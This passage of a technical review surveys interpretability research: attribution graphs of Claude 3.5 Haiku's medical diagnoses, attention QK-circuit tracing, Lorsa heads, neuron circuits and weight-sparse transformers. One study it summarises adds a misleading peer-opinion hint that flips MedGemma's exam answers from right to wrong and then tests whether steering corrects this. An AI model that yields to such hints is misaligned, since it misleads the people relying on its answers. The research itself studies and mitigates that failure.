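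The graph for the preeclampsia case is also good evidence that Haiku uses a diagnosis as an intermediate step, but not that it compares one diagnosis with another. Asking about visual disturbances is useful for a differential diagnosis because they would favour preeclampsia over a biliary disorder. But the path that Lindsey and colleagues describe runs from preeclampsia to its own symptoms, so Haiku may have chosen a typical symptom of its leading diagnosis without checking whether a biliary disorder could cause it too.

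Lindsey and colleagues are cautious about all four cases. They describe the preeclampsia prompt as a textbook example with a clear candidate diagnosis, whereas real clinical cases are often ambiguous. They also found many other active features that seemed less relevant to the diagnosis. In general, Haiku appeared to use many rough rules in parallel, some more clinically sound than others. They warn that the example doesn't justify trusting a model's medical answers without a human expert.

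The experiments also cover only one model, released in October 2024, and each graph traces a short answer that begins with a word like "neck" or "chest". Many newer models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. If such a model had already written "preeclampsia", a graph of its final answer might lead back mainly to that word, and researchers would have to trace the point where the model first wrote it.

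Queloz and Beckmann conclude that the preeclampsia graph can justify only local trust, meaning trust in this type of diagnosis for this type of case. A single prompt is weak evidence even for that, because the same circuit might not be active if the patient described her symptoms in everyday language or if the important readings were buried in a long medical record.

### Medical reasoning in open models

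A literature search found no study that traced a diagnosis through an open model with an attribution graph. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine medical features or test interventions in open models, but each covers only part of the chain from symptoms to diagnosis to answer. Graphs of a model's written reasoning differ from attribution graphs because their nodes are findings and diagnoses mentioned in the model's text, which can omit whatever led to the answer.

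Maps of where a model stores medical knowledge are closer to its internal workings, but very coarse. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* (Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo, 2025) combines four methods, including activation patching and removing whole layers, to map this knowledge in five open models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the paper links symptoms to layers 0–9 and 15–40, and diseases to layers 0–5 and possibly 27–37. These overlapping ranges are compatible with symptoms activating diagnoses, but they don't show that it happens.

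Marinescu and colleagues also mention He and colleagues' study of MedLlama-8B, a medical language model. The study identified circuits that detect a patient's symptoms whether the model is diagnosing, recommending treatment or summarising. These circuits correspond to the beginning of the preeclampsia graph, before any disease is inferred.

*Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare* (2025) used an open Olmo model with 7 billion parameters to write descriptions of patients with a given condition. The model disproportionately described patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, as Black and patients with hepatitis B as Asian. Activation patching showed that information about gender was localised. Patching a single layer affected race less than gender, and patching several neighbouring layers worked better for race, which suggests that information about race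 is more spread out.

#### Directions for broad categories of disease

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) looked for representations of disease in 11 open Qwen and Gemma models. They used 8,617 hospital discharge notes, which medical coders had assigned to 17 broad categories such as diseases of the circulatory system. For each category, they averaged the activations of sparse-autoencoder features on that category's notes, subtracted the average for all other notes, and turned the difference into a direction in the residual stream.

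Even individual features separated the categories well. In the Qwen models, the best feature for a category was more active on a note from that category than on a note from outside it 80% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The features also responded to more than disease names. On average, only two or three of the ten best features for a category were active on the name of a diagnosis by itself.

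To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers asked each model to choose the letter for each note's main category. They added the direction for the correct category to the residual stream at the last token and measured how much this raised the probability of the correct letter. They chose the layer and strength using half of the notes and measured the effect on the other half. The table gives the results for five of the models.

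| Model | Probability before | Change | Change compared with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.376 | +0.069 | +0.044 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.581 | +0.041 | +0.057 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.496 | +0.019 | +0.025 |
| MedGemma-4B | 0.483 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 0.553 | +0.001 | 0.000 |

(The last column can exceed the one before it because random directions sometimes lowered the probability.)

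Vaidyanathan and colleagues conclude that all 11 models use the directions. The results support this for the Qwen models, but the effect is close to zero in several Gemma models, and for two of them the confidence interval includes zero. Steering three models as they wrote free-text diagnoses raised the number of correct categories by only 1.1 to 2.3 per hundred notes.

The researchers also had to supply the correct category. Their experiment therefore tests whether a model can use a category it is given, but not how the model would infer that category from the symptoms. The categories are much broader than a diagnosis. One covers all complications of pregnancy, so its direction couldn't distinguish preeclampsia from the others.

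They found that the categories were about equally easy to read from a model at almost any depth, but steering the Qwen models' answers worked best roughly 60% to 85% of the way through. A disease feature can therefore be clearly active at a layer where changing it has little effect.

#### From the patient's story to the answer

Haiku's answers were ordinary words, so a feature for visual disturbances could promote the answer directly. Many medical benchmarks instead ask for the letter of a multiple-choice option. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) examined how answering with a letter changes what happens inside two Gemma 3 models and Qwen3-8B. The models read 60 patient descriptions and decided how urgently each patient needed care, either in free text or by choosing from four options.

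When patients were described in everyday language, the free-text format raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 16.7 percentage points but lowered the larger one's by 10. Yet medical features were active on the patient's story in both formats, and a simple classifier could predict from the models' activity on the story whether the patient needed emergency care.

These medical features were inactive at the token where the models chose a letter, so they contributed nothing directly to the choice. In the two Gemma models, features that were most active on the multiple-choice instructions accounted for over 91% of the direct contributions to the letters, counting both positive and negative contributions.

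The models may still have used information about the patient. Attention heads could have carried medical information to the last token in another form, and the researchers tracked only three medical features per layer. An attribution graph would help because it includes indirect paths from the story to the letter.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) describes a related gap in medical triage. The models' internal activity distinguished hazardous cases almost perfectly, but their answers scored more than 50 percentage points lower. The study tested four kinds of intervention to correct the errors. Only one, steering the model along a learned direction for truthfulness, corrected more answers than it made wrong, and it corrected fewer than a quarter of the missed hazards.

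#### Attempts to correct wrong answers

In *Benchmark Integrity and Reasoning-Trace Errors in Medical Question Answering*, Liu, Liu and Wright (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning. When they strengthened features that were active around words typical of reasoning, accuracy on MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, rose from 56.8% to 59.7%. These features concern reasoning in general, and they didn't trace how the features interact with those for symptoms or diseases.

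Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, studied a failure in MedGemma-27B, Google's open medical model. They added a false hint to exam questions, stating that most of the user's colleagues believed a certain wrong answer was correct. Across 1,273 questions, the hint changed 135 of the model's answers from right to wrong.

The researchers first suppressed the features whose activity the hint had changed most, but this corrected none of the answers. They then calculated the average change the hint caused in the whole residual stream at layer 29 and subtracted twice that amount, which corrected 21.9% of the answers. The model still answered 91.2% of the same questions correctly without the hint. Using separate directions for different groups of prompts raised the share of corrected answers to 29.2%.

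Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz conclude that the model represents the hint with many features, which change from layer to layer, so the hint can still affect the answer when a few are suppressed. If so, this failure is very different from the preeclampsia case, in which inhibiting one group of features changed the answer. But they chose the features by how much their activity changed rather than by how much they contributed to the wrong answer, and the most active features are often not the most influential. Tracing back from the wrong letter might have identified a different group to suppress.

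## Why the model attends where it does

In the preeclampsia case, attention heads carried information from the patient's symptoms to the position where Haiku chose its question. The graph shows what information the heads carried, but not why they attended to those words. This omission hardly matters on some prompts, but it matters a lot when most of the model's computation goes into finding the right word to attend to.

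### The two halves of an attention head

In each attention head, the query-key (QK) circuit determines which positions the head reads from, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what it writes after reading there.

The query is $W_Q x_i$, where $x_i$ is the residual stream at the position that receives information. The key is $W_K x_j$, where $x_j$ is the stream at a position the head could read from. Their dot product is the attention score:

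$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)\cdot(W_K x_j) = x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top} W_K$$

The head computes a score for every position it could read from, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, so scores of 4 and 2 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Most models divide the scores by a constant before applying softmax. The OV circuit is the product $W_O W_V$, which turns $x_j$ into what the head writes at position $i$.

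Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights so that the effects shown by a graph's arrows can be added. The arrows therefore include the OV circuit but not the QK circuit. If a feature's only role is to make a head attend to a certain word, it has no arrow to the answer. Switching it off in the local replacement model doesn't change the answer, even if switching it off in the original model would.

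Researchers can still plot the attention weights, so *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK circuit as the half that is already readable. But a plot shows only where a head reads, and sometimes that location makes no sense. Luger, Kamath and colleagues give an example in *HeadVis* (2026), which presents a tool for examining attention heads. In a text about a trip to Zambia, one of Haiku's heads attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to "a" in "we've had a real laugh". An earlier head had written features for Zambia at "a". When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, so the head seems to respond to a mismatch between the two countries.

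### Two graphs that skip the important step

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" on the earlier token have arrows to "say Sally" features and to the output. The graph shows that Haiku copied "Sally" from the earlier token, but not why it attended to that token.

Small transformers with only two attention layers can do the same task, and researchers worked out their mechanism years ago. It takes two heads:

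1. At "Sally", a previous token head reads from the first "Aunt" and records that the preceding word was "Aunt".
2. At the second "Aunt", an induction head produces a query that matches this record. It therefore attends to "Sally", and its OV circuit copies the name.

In general, an induction head continues a sequence of the form A, B … A with B. In the first step, an earlier head records at B that the previous token was A. This record affects only the induction head's key, so a graph with frozen attention can't connect it to the answer. Ameisen and colleagues accept that their method might be considered a step backwards here, because earlier methods did explain induction.

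In the second failure, the missing part of the explanation is harder to guess. Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, where options A, B and C are 1776, 1945 and 1865. The graph leads back to the token "B" and to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)", but it contains nothing about why 1945 is correct.

Investigating by hand, Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seem to be active on the correct option in multiple-choice questions. Interventions showed that these features were crucial to the answer. The researchers suggested that one head copies "B" to the tokens for 1945, and that a head at the end of the prompt then attends to the option marked as correct. Alternatively, they suggested, the model might tag each letter and its option as belonging together and use the tag to read the letter directly. They couldn't tell from the graph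 which explanation was right.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, add the missing half. Their method relies on the fact that the attention score, unlike the weights, is a simple product of the two residual streams. If a sparse autoencoder describes each stream as a sum of feature directions, then

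$$x_i = \sum_m a_m d_m + r_i, \qquad x_j = \sum_n b_n d_n + r_j$$

where $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activations of the features at the two positions, and $r_i$ and $r_j$ contain the autoencoder's bias and whatever the features miss. Substituting these sums into the formula for the score gives

$$s_{ij} = \sum_m \sum_n a_m b_n \left(d_m^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_n\right) + \text{terms that involve } r_i \text{ or } r_j$$

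Each term in the double sum pairs one feature on the query side with one on the key side. The term is positive if the pair makes the head more likely to attend to the key's position and negative if it makes the head less likely to. Researchers can rank the pairs by the size of their terms.

For example, when a version of the earlier text about "Aunt Mary Sue" ends at the second "Aunt Mary", Haiku completes it with "Sue". Kamath and colleagues found two separate reasons why the heads at the second "Mary" attend to "Sue". "Mary" features on the query side match key-side features for the word after "Mary", and features for the name of an aunt or uncle appear on both sides and match. The table uses invented numbers to show how such an attention score could be divided into parts.

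| Query side | Key side: word after "Mary" | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle |
|---|---|---|
| "Mary" | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Name of an aunt or uncle | 0.1 | 1.3 |

The total score for "Sue" is 4. If the only other position has a score of 2, "Sue" gets a weight of 0.88. Removing the "Mary" features from the query would lower the score for "Sue" to 1.4 and the weight to 0.35. Real scores have many more contributions, including a general preference for names that doesn't depend on any particular query feature.

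Researchers also need to know which heads produced the arrow they want to explain. This is difficult in a transcoder graph, because an arrow between distant layers can pass through a chain of heads. With ten heads per layer and the option of skipping each layer, there are $11^5$, or about 160,000, possible routes through five layers. Kamath and colleagues therefore used features from sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at every layer, and drew arrows only between adjacent layers. Each route then passes through at most one head. For a source feature at position $j$ and a target feature at position $i$, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, the contribution of head $h$ is

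$$a_s\, a_t\, A^h_{ij}\left(v_t^{\top} W_O^h W_V^h\, v_s\right)$$

where $A^h_{ij}$ is the head's attention weight. The researchers call this the head loading. The drawback is that these graphs no longer use transcoders, so arrows that pass through an MLP layer are only approximations and may hold only for the prompt in question. Two alternatives that avoid the chains in other ways produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

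### What the feature pairs reveal

For the Aunt Sally text, the method recovers both steps of induction. In the first step, "first name" features at "Sally" match features for a title such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", and the heads record that the previous word was "Aunt". In the second step, the heads that copy "Sally" attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular, which is broader than a match on the word "Aunt".

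To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features at "Sally" that represent the name of an aunt or uncle, but only where the selected heads computed their keys. Haiku then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". The experiment was well targeted because it left the heads' OV circuits untouched, so the heads could still have copied the name if they had kept attending to "Sally".

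Luger and colleagues found an even looser form of induction in a head that responds to rhyme. On reaching "gleam" at the end of a line of verse, the head attends to the line break after "dream". It differs from an ordinary induction head only in its QK circuit, where the query and key features match on the vowel sound. The OV circuit copies the line break as usual.

For the World War II question, the heads that pick out option B match a query feature with a key feature. The query feature represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question, and the key feature represents a correct answer. The heads also attend, more weakly, to correct answers in any context. Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "correct answer" features on option B and added them to option A or C. They report that the results support this mechanism.

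This explains how Haiku gets from a correct option to its letter, but it is still only partly clear how Haiku recognises 1945 as correct. In the graph, the "correct answer" features seem to combine features for 1945 as the end of the war with features for "end of World War 2" in the question, but error nodes hide the inputs from other tokens.

The method also uncovered a mechanism the researchers hadn't expected. Haiku says yes when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence for the expected process, in which the model recalls the colour of a banana and compares it with the colour in the question. Features on the word "banana" lead to the answer in both cases, but the way they differ doesn't explain why one answer is yes and the other no.

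The model uses different heads for the two versions. In "concordance heads", pairing yellow with banana raises the attention score, and pairing red with banana lowers it. In "discordance heads", the effects are reversed. Each kind of head then supports a different answer, so the same "banana" features can lead to either one. A graph that adds up the contributions of all heads would hide this difference.

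When the researchers strengthened a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one in the concordance heads' queries, Haiku's answer to the yellow question changed to no. The same heads seem to check arithmetic. In "18+5=23", features at "23" that represent numbers separated by an interval of 5 match the "5", which raises the heads' score. Haiku can apparently check a sum this way without working it out, whereas it does work out the answer when it adds 36 and 59. The researchers call this conclusion preliminary.

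Researchers also confirmed an earlier guess about the French prompt "Le contraire de 'petit' est" ("The opposite of 'small' is"). A limited set of heads turns features for "small" into features for "large". Inhibiting the "opposite" features on the query side made Haiku predict words similar in meaning to "petit", such as "faible".

### Too many pairs, too many heads

The method's most obvious drawback is the number of feature pairs. If 100 features are active at each of two positions, there are 10,000 pairs to examine for one head, and a different set for every other position the head could attend to. Sorting the pairs by the size of their contributions helps when a few dominate, but many small contributions can also add up.

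The list explains a single score, but the head uses attention weights, each of which depends on all the scores. In the example above, "Sue" has a score of 4 and a weight of 0.88. If another position's score rose from 2 to 4, the weight on "Sue" would drop to 0.5, even though its feature pairs had not changed. Researchers can also examine the pairs at other positions, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify which ones keep a head from attending to those positions.

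Several heads usually contribute to the same behavior. To stop Haiku from predicting "Sally", the researchers had to change 3% to 10% of its heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, later heads start attending to it. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

A head can also do more than its role on one prompt suggests. Luger and colleagues found that a head known for helping Haiku track the width of a line of text also links the fragments of long words and of years such as 1776. Among years, it attends strongly only for 1000 to 1986, a limit that its feature pairs did not show. For the head that selects answers, none of the strongest examples in ordinary text were multiple-choice questions. That head seems to find whatever content the model has marked as relevant, for instance in a dialogue between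 two speakers. The researchers think this may be a single general behaviour, but they can't yet describe it precisely enough to test.

### Replacing attention layers with simpler parts

Transcoders made MLP layers easier to trace by replacing neurons with features. Researchers would like to do the same for attention. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes Anthropic's first attempt, which trained a layer of many simple heads to imitate the original attention layer. Some of the heads were interpretable, but the results were messy and problems with training the layer remained unsolved.

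Multi-token transcoders were more successful. Each of their features moves information using its own mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When each feature was limited to one head, the transcoder needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. This suggests that single behaviours are spread over several heads, a hypothesis called attention superposition. However, these transcoders take the original attention patterns as given, so they don't explain why a head attends to a word.

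He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, built a replacement that learns its own attention patterns, called Lorsa. Each Lorsa head reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$. Its activation at position $i$ is

$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(w_v \cdot x_j)$$

and it adds $z_i w_o$ to the layer's output. Only the heads with the largest activations at each token contribute.

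| | Pythia-160M | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters compared with the original layer | 8 times | 8 times |

In automated tests on Pythia, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as autoencoder features. They scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons, lower in 3, and tied in the rest. In Llama, three heads together identify the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and a third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so 36 is the only number that all three respond to.

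He and colleagues found that about a quarter of Lorsa heads correspond to several original heads. One that performs induction only for the word "you" draws almost equally on two of Pythia's heads, but both are induction heads that researchers can understand separately. Luger and colleagues suspect that attention superposition exists, but say they have not confirmed any behaviour in a real language model that makes sense only when several heads are viewed together. The evidence for it so far is mostly that replacements work better when they can combine heads.

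Lorsa splits general induction into too many narrow heads, such as one for last names and another for abbreviations, because each head writes in only one direction. Its QK circuits also remain complicated. Making them smaller hurt performance, so He and colleagues kept them at their original size and shared each one among a group of heads. Explaining where a Lorsa head attends therefore still requires looking at pairs of features.

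Other researchers simplify the QK circuit directly. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) isolates the part of the query and key vectors that represents one feature by varying that feature while holding the others constant. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) splits the weight matrices into components. In one negative name mover head from the indirect-object circuit, the largest contributions to attention from the token "to" to the token "Mary" came from query-side components for prepositions and verbs and key-side components for names.

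A more drastic option is to change the model itself. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further with a penalty for every attention connection, while keeping prediction accuracy close to its original level. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its connections and OLMo-7B kept 0.44%. Circuits in these models needed up to four times fewer heads and up to 100 times fewer connections. The method could help build models that are easier to inspect, but a circuit in the retrained model isn't necessarily the one the original used. The training texts were short (64 tokens for GPT-2 and 512 for OLMo), so it's unclear whether such sparse attention would be enough for long documents.

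Few researchers outside the groups that developed these methods seem to use them yet. Lin and colleagues added attention nodes to Neuronpedia for one Qwen 3 model. These nodes are Lorsa heads from He and colleagues' group at Fudan University, and selecting one shows the feature pairs that contribute most to its attention. Other circuit-tracing studies from 2026, including *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* and *DifFRACT*, still keep the original attention patterns fixed.

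## Features, neurons or weights as the parts of a circuit

Most attribution graphs describe MLP layers with learned features. These features come from a second network, which takes a lot of compute to train and never reproduces the original model exactly. A model's own neurons need no extra training and leave no error nodes, so researchers need a good reason not to use them.

### The argument for learned features

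The usual reason is an argument with three steps:

1. Neurons mix concepts, so a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things.
2. Mixed parts make unreadable circuits, because a connection between two such neurons could concern any pairing of their meanings.
3. A second network therefore has to separate the concepts before anyone can read a circuit.

The evidence that neurons mix concepts comes largely from small or old models. In Bricken and colleagues' study, the annotator could not form a guess about the median neuron, but the model had only one layer and 512 neurons. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) studied a larger model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and a language model then predicted the neuron's activations from the explanation. According to the blog post *superposition is not just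 neuron polysemanticity*, the explanations captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7%. Poor predictions can also result from a bad explanation by GPT-4, so 1.7% is not the share of neurons with a single meaning.

Mixed neurons hindered early research on InceptionV1, and *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that sparse autoencoders split some of them into cleaner features. Mixed neurons matter less when researchers trace a single prompt. If a neuron responds to both Korean text and academic citations, and the prompt is a Korean sentence with no citations, it's fairly clear that the neuron is responding to the Korean. Mixed neurons are a much bigger problem for a map meant to hold for every text.

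The conclusion that a second network has to separate the concepts is the weakest part of the argument. Researchers could instead train models whose parts mix fewer concepts, or split up the weights rather than the activations.

Ameisen and colleagues compared features with neurons directly. They counted a neuron as active only if its activation was above a threshold, and treated activations below it as error. Both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders scored better than these thresholded neurons on the team's measures of accuracy and interpretability.

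However, a strongly active neuron isn't necessarily important, as with the features on the Kobe Bryant prompt, so an activation threshold can discard neurons that matter. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) object that Ameisen and colleagues didn't report the more obvious test of running their own tracing algorithm with neurons in place of features.

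### Tracing circuits of neurons

Arora and colleagues compared neurons with sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. Neurons did much better than in earlier comparisons, for two reasons.

The gap that Marks and colleagues found between features and neurons probably comes partly from the choice of which numbers to call neurons. Earlier comparisons used the entries of the vector that an MLP layer adds to the residual stream, rather than the longer list of activations from which the layer computes that vector. The nonlinear function acts on each activation separately, so individual activations have some tendency to acquire a meaning during training, but nothing similar applies to the output entries. A single activation can also affect thousands of output entries, so a circuit may need thousands of output entries to represent it. Circuits made of activations were about 100 times smaller than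 circuits made of output entries.

The other reason is a better way of scoring each neuron's contribution, called RelP, which Jafari and colleagues developed at about the same time. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a prompt and record its activations.
2. Make a linear version of the model for this prompt. Fix the attention weights and normalisation divisors, as in an attribution graph. The activation function multiplies its input $x$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on $x$, so fix that number too.
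3. Wherever the model multiplies two of its own values, give each value half the credit.
4. Run one backward pass through the linear version to find how much each neuron affects the logit difference.

The score of neuron $v$ is

$$R_v = \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial \tilde m}{\partial v}$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $x'$ an altered prompt, and $\tilde m$ the logit difference in the linear version.

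The half-credit rule is necessary because Llama uses gated MLP layers, in which each neuron's activation is the product of two numbers. If these are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. An ordinary gradient calculation would credit each number with all 6, for a total of 12. The rule credits each with 3, so the contributions in every layer add up to the same total.

To test the method, the researchers ranked neurons on 300 pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", after which the model has to choose between "are" and "is". They kept the highest-scoring neurons, set all the others to their average activations in the original model, and measured the model's performance on 40 new pairs. In a second test, they disabled only the chosen neurons. About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for almost perfect results on both tests.

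Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than autoencoder features with the older scoring method, which combines gradients from ten points. RelP removed this difference and needed one backward pass instead of ten. Neurons also did well when the researchers scored them without altered prompts, which is useful for ordinary text that has no natural altered version.

The result is strong for matching verbs to subjects, and further tests on two Gemma 2 models support it. But the comparison used only one publicly available set of autoencoders for Llama and didn't include cross-layer transcoders. Even a small set of neurons may not form a readable circuit. When Arora and colleagues scored the connections between the 1,000 most important neurons, they had to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80% of the model's performance.

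Scores for the less important neurons also seem to depend on details of the method. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) used RelP to find an 18-neuron circuit in Pythia-1B, and compared two versions of the method that differ in whether neurons get credit for effects that pass through later MLP layers. The two rankings shared 42 of their top 50 neurons but only 356 of their top 1,024. All 18 neurons in the circuit were among the top 35 in both rankings, so the choice of version probably doesn't affect this circuit, but it might affect one with several hundred neurons.

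#### Dallas and Austin without features

Arora and colleagues also traced the Dallas question in the chat version of Llama. They found 257 influential neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically generated descriptions seemed especially meaningful. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Suppressing the two Texas neurons made Llama name the capitals of other states.

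Surprisingly, changing just one neuron switched Llama's answer from the capital to the state, for instance from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 similar questions. This neuron is described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals.

The agreement between two different models is encouraging, but the researchers knew which groups to look for and left out 234 of the 257 neurons. Some of the labels are also imprecise. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons to words that end in "un". These neurons may well help to produce "Austin" on this prompt, but their labels don't describe what else they do. ADAG builds on this method and groups neurons automatically, which removes some of the manual selection.

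### Whether neurons are mixed at all

Small sets of neurons can control an answer even if each neuron has several unrelated meanings. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, went much further in his October 2026 essay "Neural Networks are Already Clean". He argued that most neurons have one main meaning, and that researchers often missed it because their tools were poor and they looked for the wrong sort of concept. Cammarata had earlier helped establish the opposite view as a co-author of both *Zoom In* and the GPT-2 XL study.

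Cammarata's main example is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. For years, it was a standard illustration of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts, but Cammarata now thinks it detects V shapes. The Hindustan Times reports that it also responds to foxes' faces and pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. These results support the V-shape explanation better than the cats and cars alone, because they show that it also fits images outside the original puzzle. Cammarata made clear in a later revision that the neuron does still detect cats and cars.

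The essay calls the general pattern recursive generalisation. During training, a neuron that detects one thing begins to respond to related things, and then to things related to those. One language-model neuron that responded to the letters "iy" came to respond to "diy" and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters. Cammarata expects a neuron's meanings to be related, so that knowing one helps to explain the others, whereas the superposition hypothesis allows them to be unrelated.

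#### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Cammarata supports the claim with estimates for two language models, and press reports have set these against the result from 2023.

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units examined | About 307,000 neurons | 500 randomly chosen neurons | Neuron poles |
| Standard | A short explanation captures over half the variance | One main meaning | One main job, often with small related offshoots |
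| Share that met it | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The 1.7% and 70% figures are for the same model, so the neurons haven't changed. The explanations are better, because Cammarata worked with much more capable AI tools, but the standard is also different. A description such as "V shapes" could be right about the images that activate a neuron most and still predict less than half of the variance, because it might miss many weaker responses. That neuron would count under the 2026 standard but not the 2023 one. A random sample of 500 gives a margin of error of only about 4 percentage points, so the sample size is not the problem.

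The Qwen figure also differs because neurons in gated layers can have positive or negative activations, and the essay treats the two directions as separate poles. If 90% of poles had one main job and the poles were independent, only 81% of neurons would have one main job in each direction, and those two jobs could still be unrelated. Another 7% or so of poles have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* notes that these figures depend on the thresholds chosen. We would need to score old and new explanations by the same test to know how much of the improvement is real.

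#### Objections to the essay

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, calls the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objects in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

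The disagreement is partly about when several meanings count as one. Cammarata suggests that if a neuron has two or three related meanings, researchers should treat them as a group, because they may function similarly in the network even if they look different to people. The newsletter post *The Beauty of Something Grown* illustrates this with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and warships, which seem unrelated but are all produced in Italy.

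The danger is that a clever person, or a language model with plenty of time, can find a link between almost any four things. In a chain like the one from "iy" to "do it yourself", the first and last items don't need to have anything in common. Researchers could check for this by mixing examples from two randomly chosen neurons and seeing how often the same procedure still finds a single meaning. If it often did, the 70% and 90% figures would be weak evidence about neurons.

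Nanda also worries that researchers can't be sure they have found everything a neuron does, because its role might change completely when another neuron is active. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects and a neuron for socks form part of a plan to take over the world when both are active. Understanding each neuron separately would not reveal this.

Even if the Qwen figure is right, it wouldn't make circuits easy to read. If each pole had a 90% chance of having a single main job, about 26 neurons would lack one in a circuit of 257, like the one for Dallas. A concept such as Texas could also be spread over many neurons even if each had one main job, so researchers might still need to group neurons to find it. And the labels don't describe the connections that make a set of neurons a circuit.

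Cammarata calls his argument a working hypothesis and the language-model results preliminary. He reports similar results in models with up to trillions of parameters, but leaves the details to a forthcoming companion paper. For now, the essay is a good reason to test neurons before assuming they are unreadable, but not enough reason to abandon learned features.

### Models with mostly zero weights

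Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of the model's weights to be zero throughout training. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

This makes circuits smaller because each part of the model has few connections. Tracing a unit back through three layers would involve a billion paths if every unit received input from 1,000 others, but only 27 if each received input from three.

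The researchers tested the models on simple programming tasks. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the required accuracy. The remaining circuits were, on average, roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar prediction error. When the researchers instead disabled only the circuit, a tiny fraction of the model, performance on the task fell severely.

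One of the tasks is to close a Python string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit contains a neuron that detects quotation marks of either type and another that distinguishes single from double. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies its type from the second. Unlike an attribution graph with frozen attention, this account covers both where the head attends and what it copies.

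Researchers can sometimes explain individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports explanations for a substantial share of the non-zero weights in weight-sparse transformers, and for far fewer in ordinary ones. A weight can still be part of many circuits and do something different in each, so an explanation from one task may not apply to another.

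The main drawback is that these models are less capable than ordinary models trained with similar computing power. The gap narrowed as the models got larger, but Gao and colleagues found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. The commercial models that people most want to understand are far larger.

Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, to connect the two. At each layer, linear maps called bridges convert the activations of one model into those of the other. They trained the bridges so that a computation could switch between sparse and ordinary layers and still predict text well. A researcher could then find a circuit in the sparse model and use a bridge to test it in the ordinary one.

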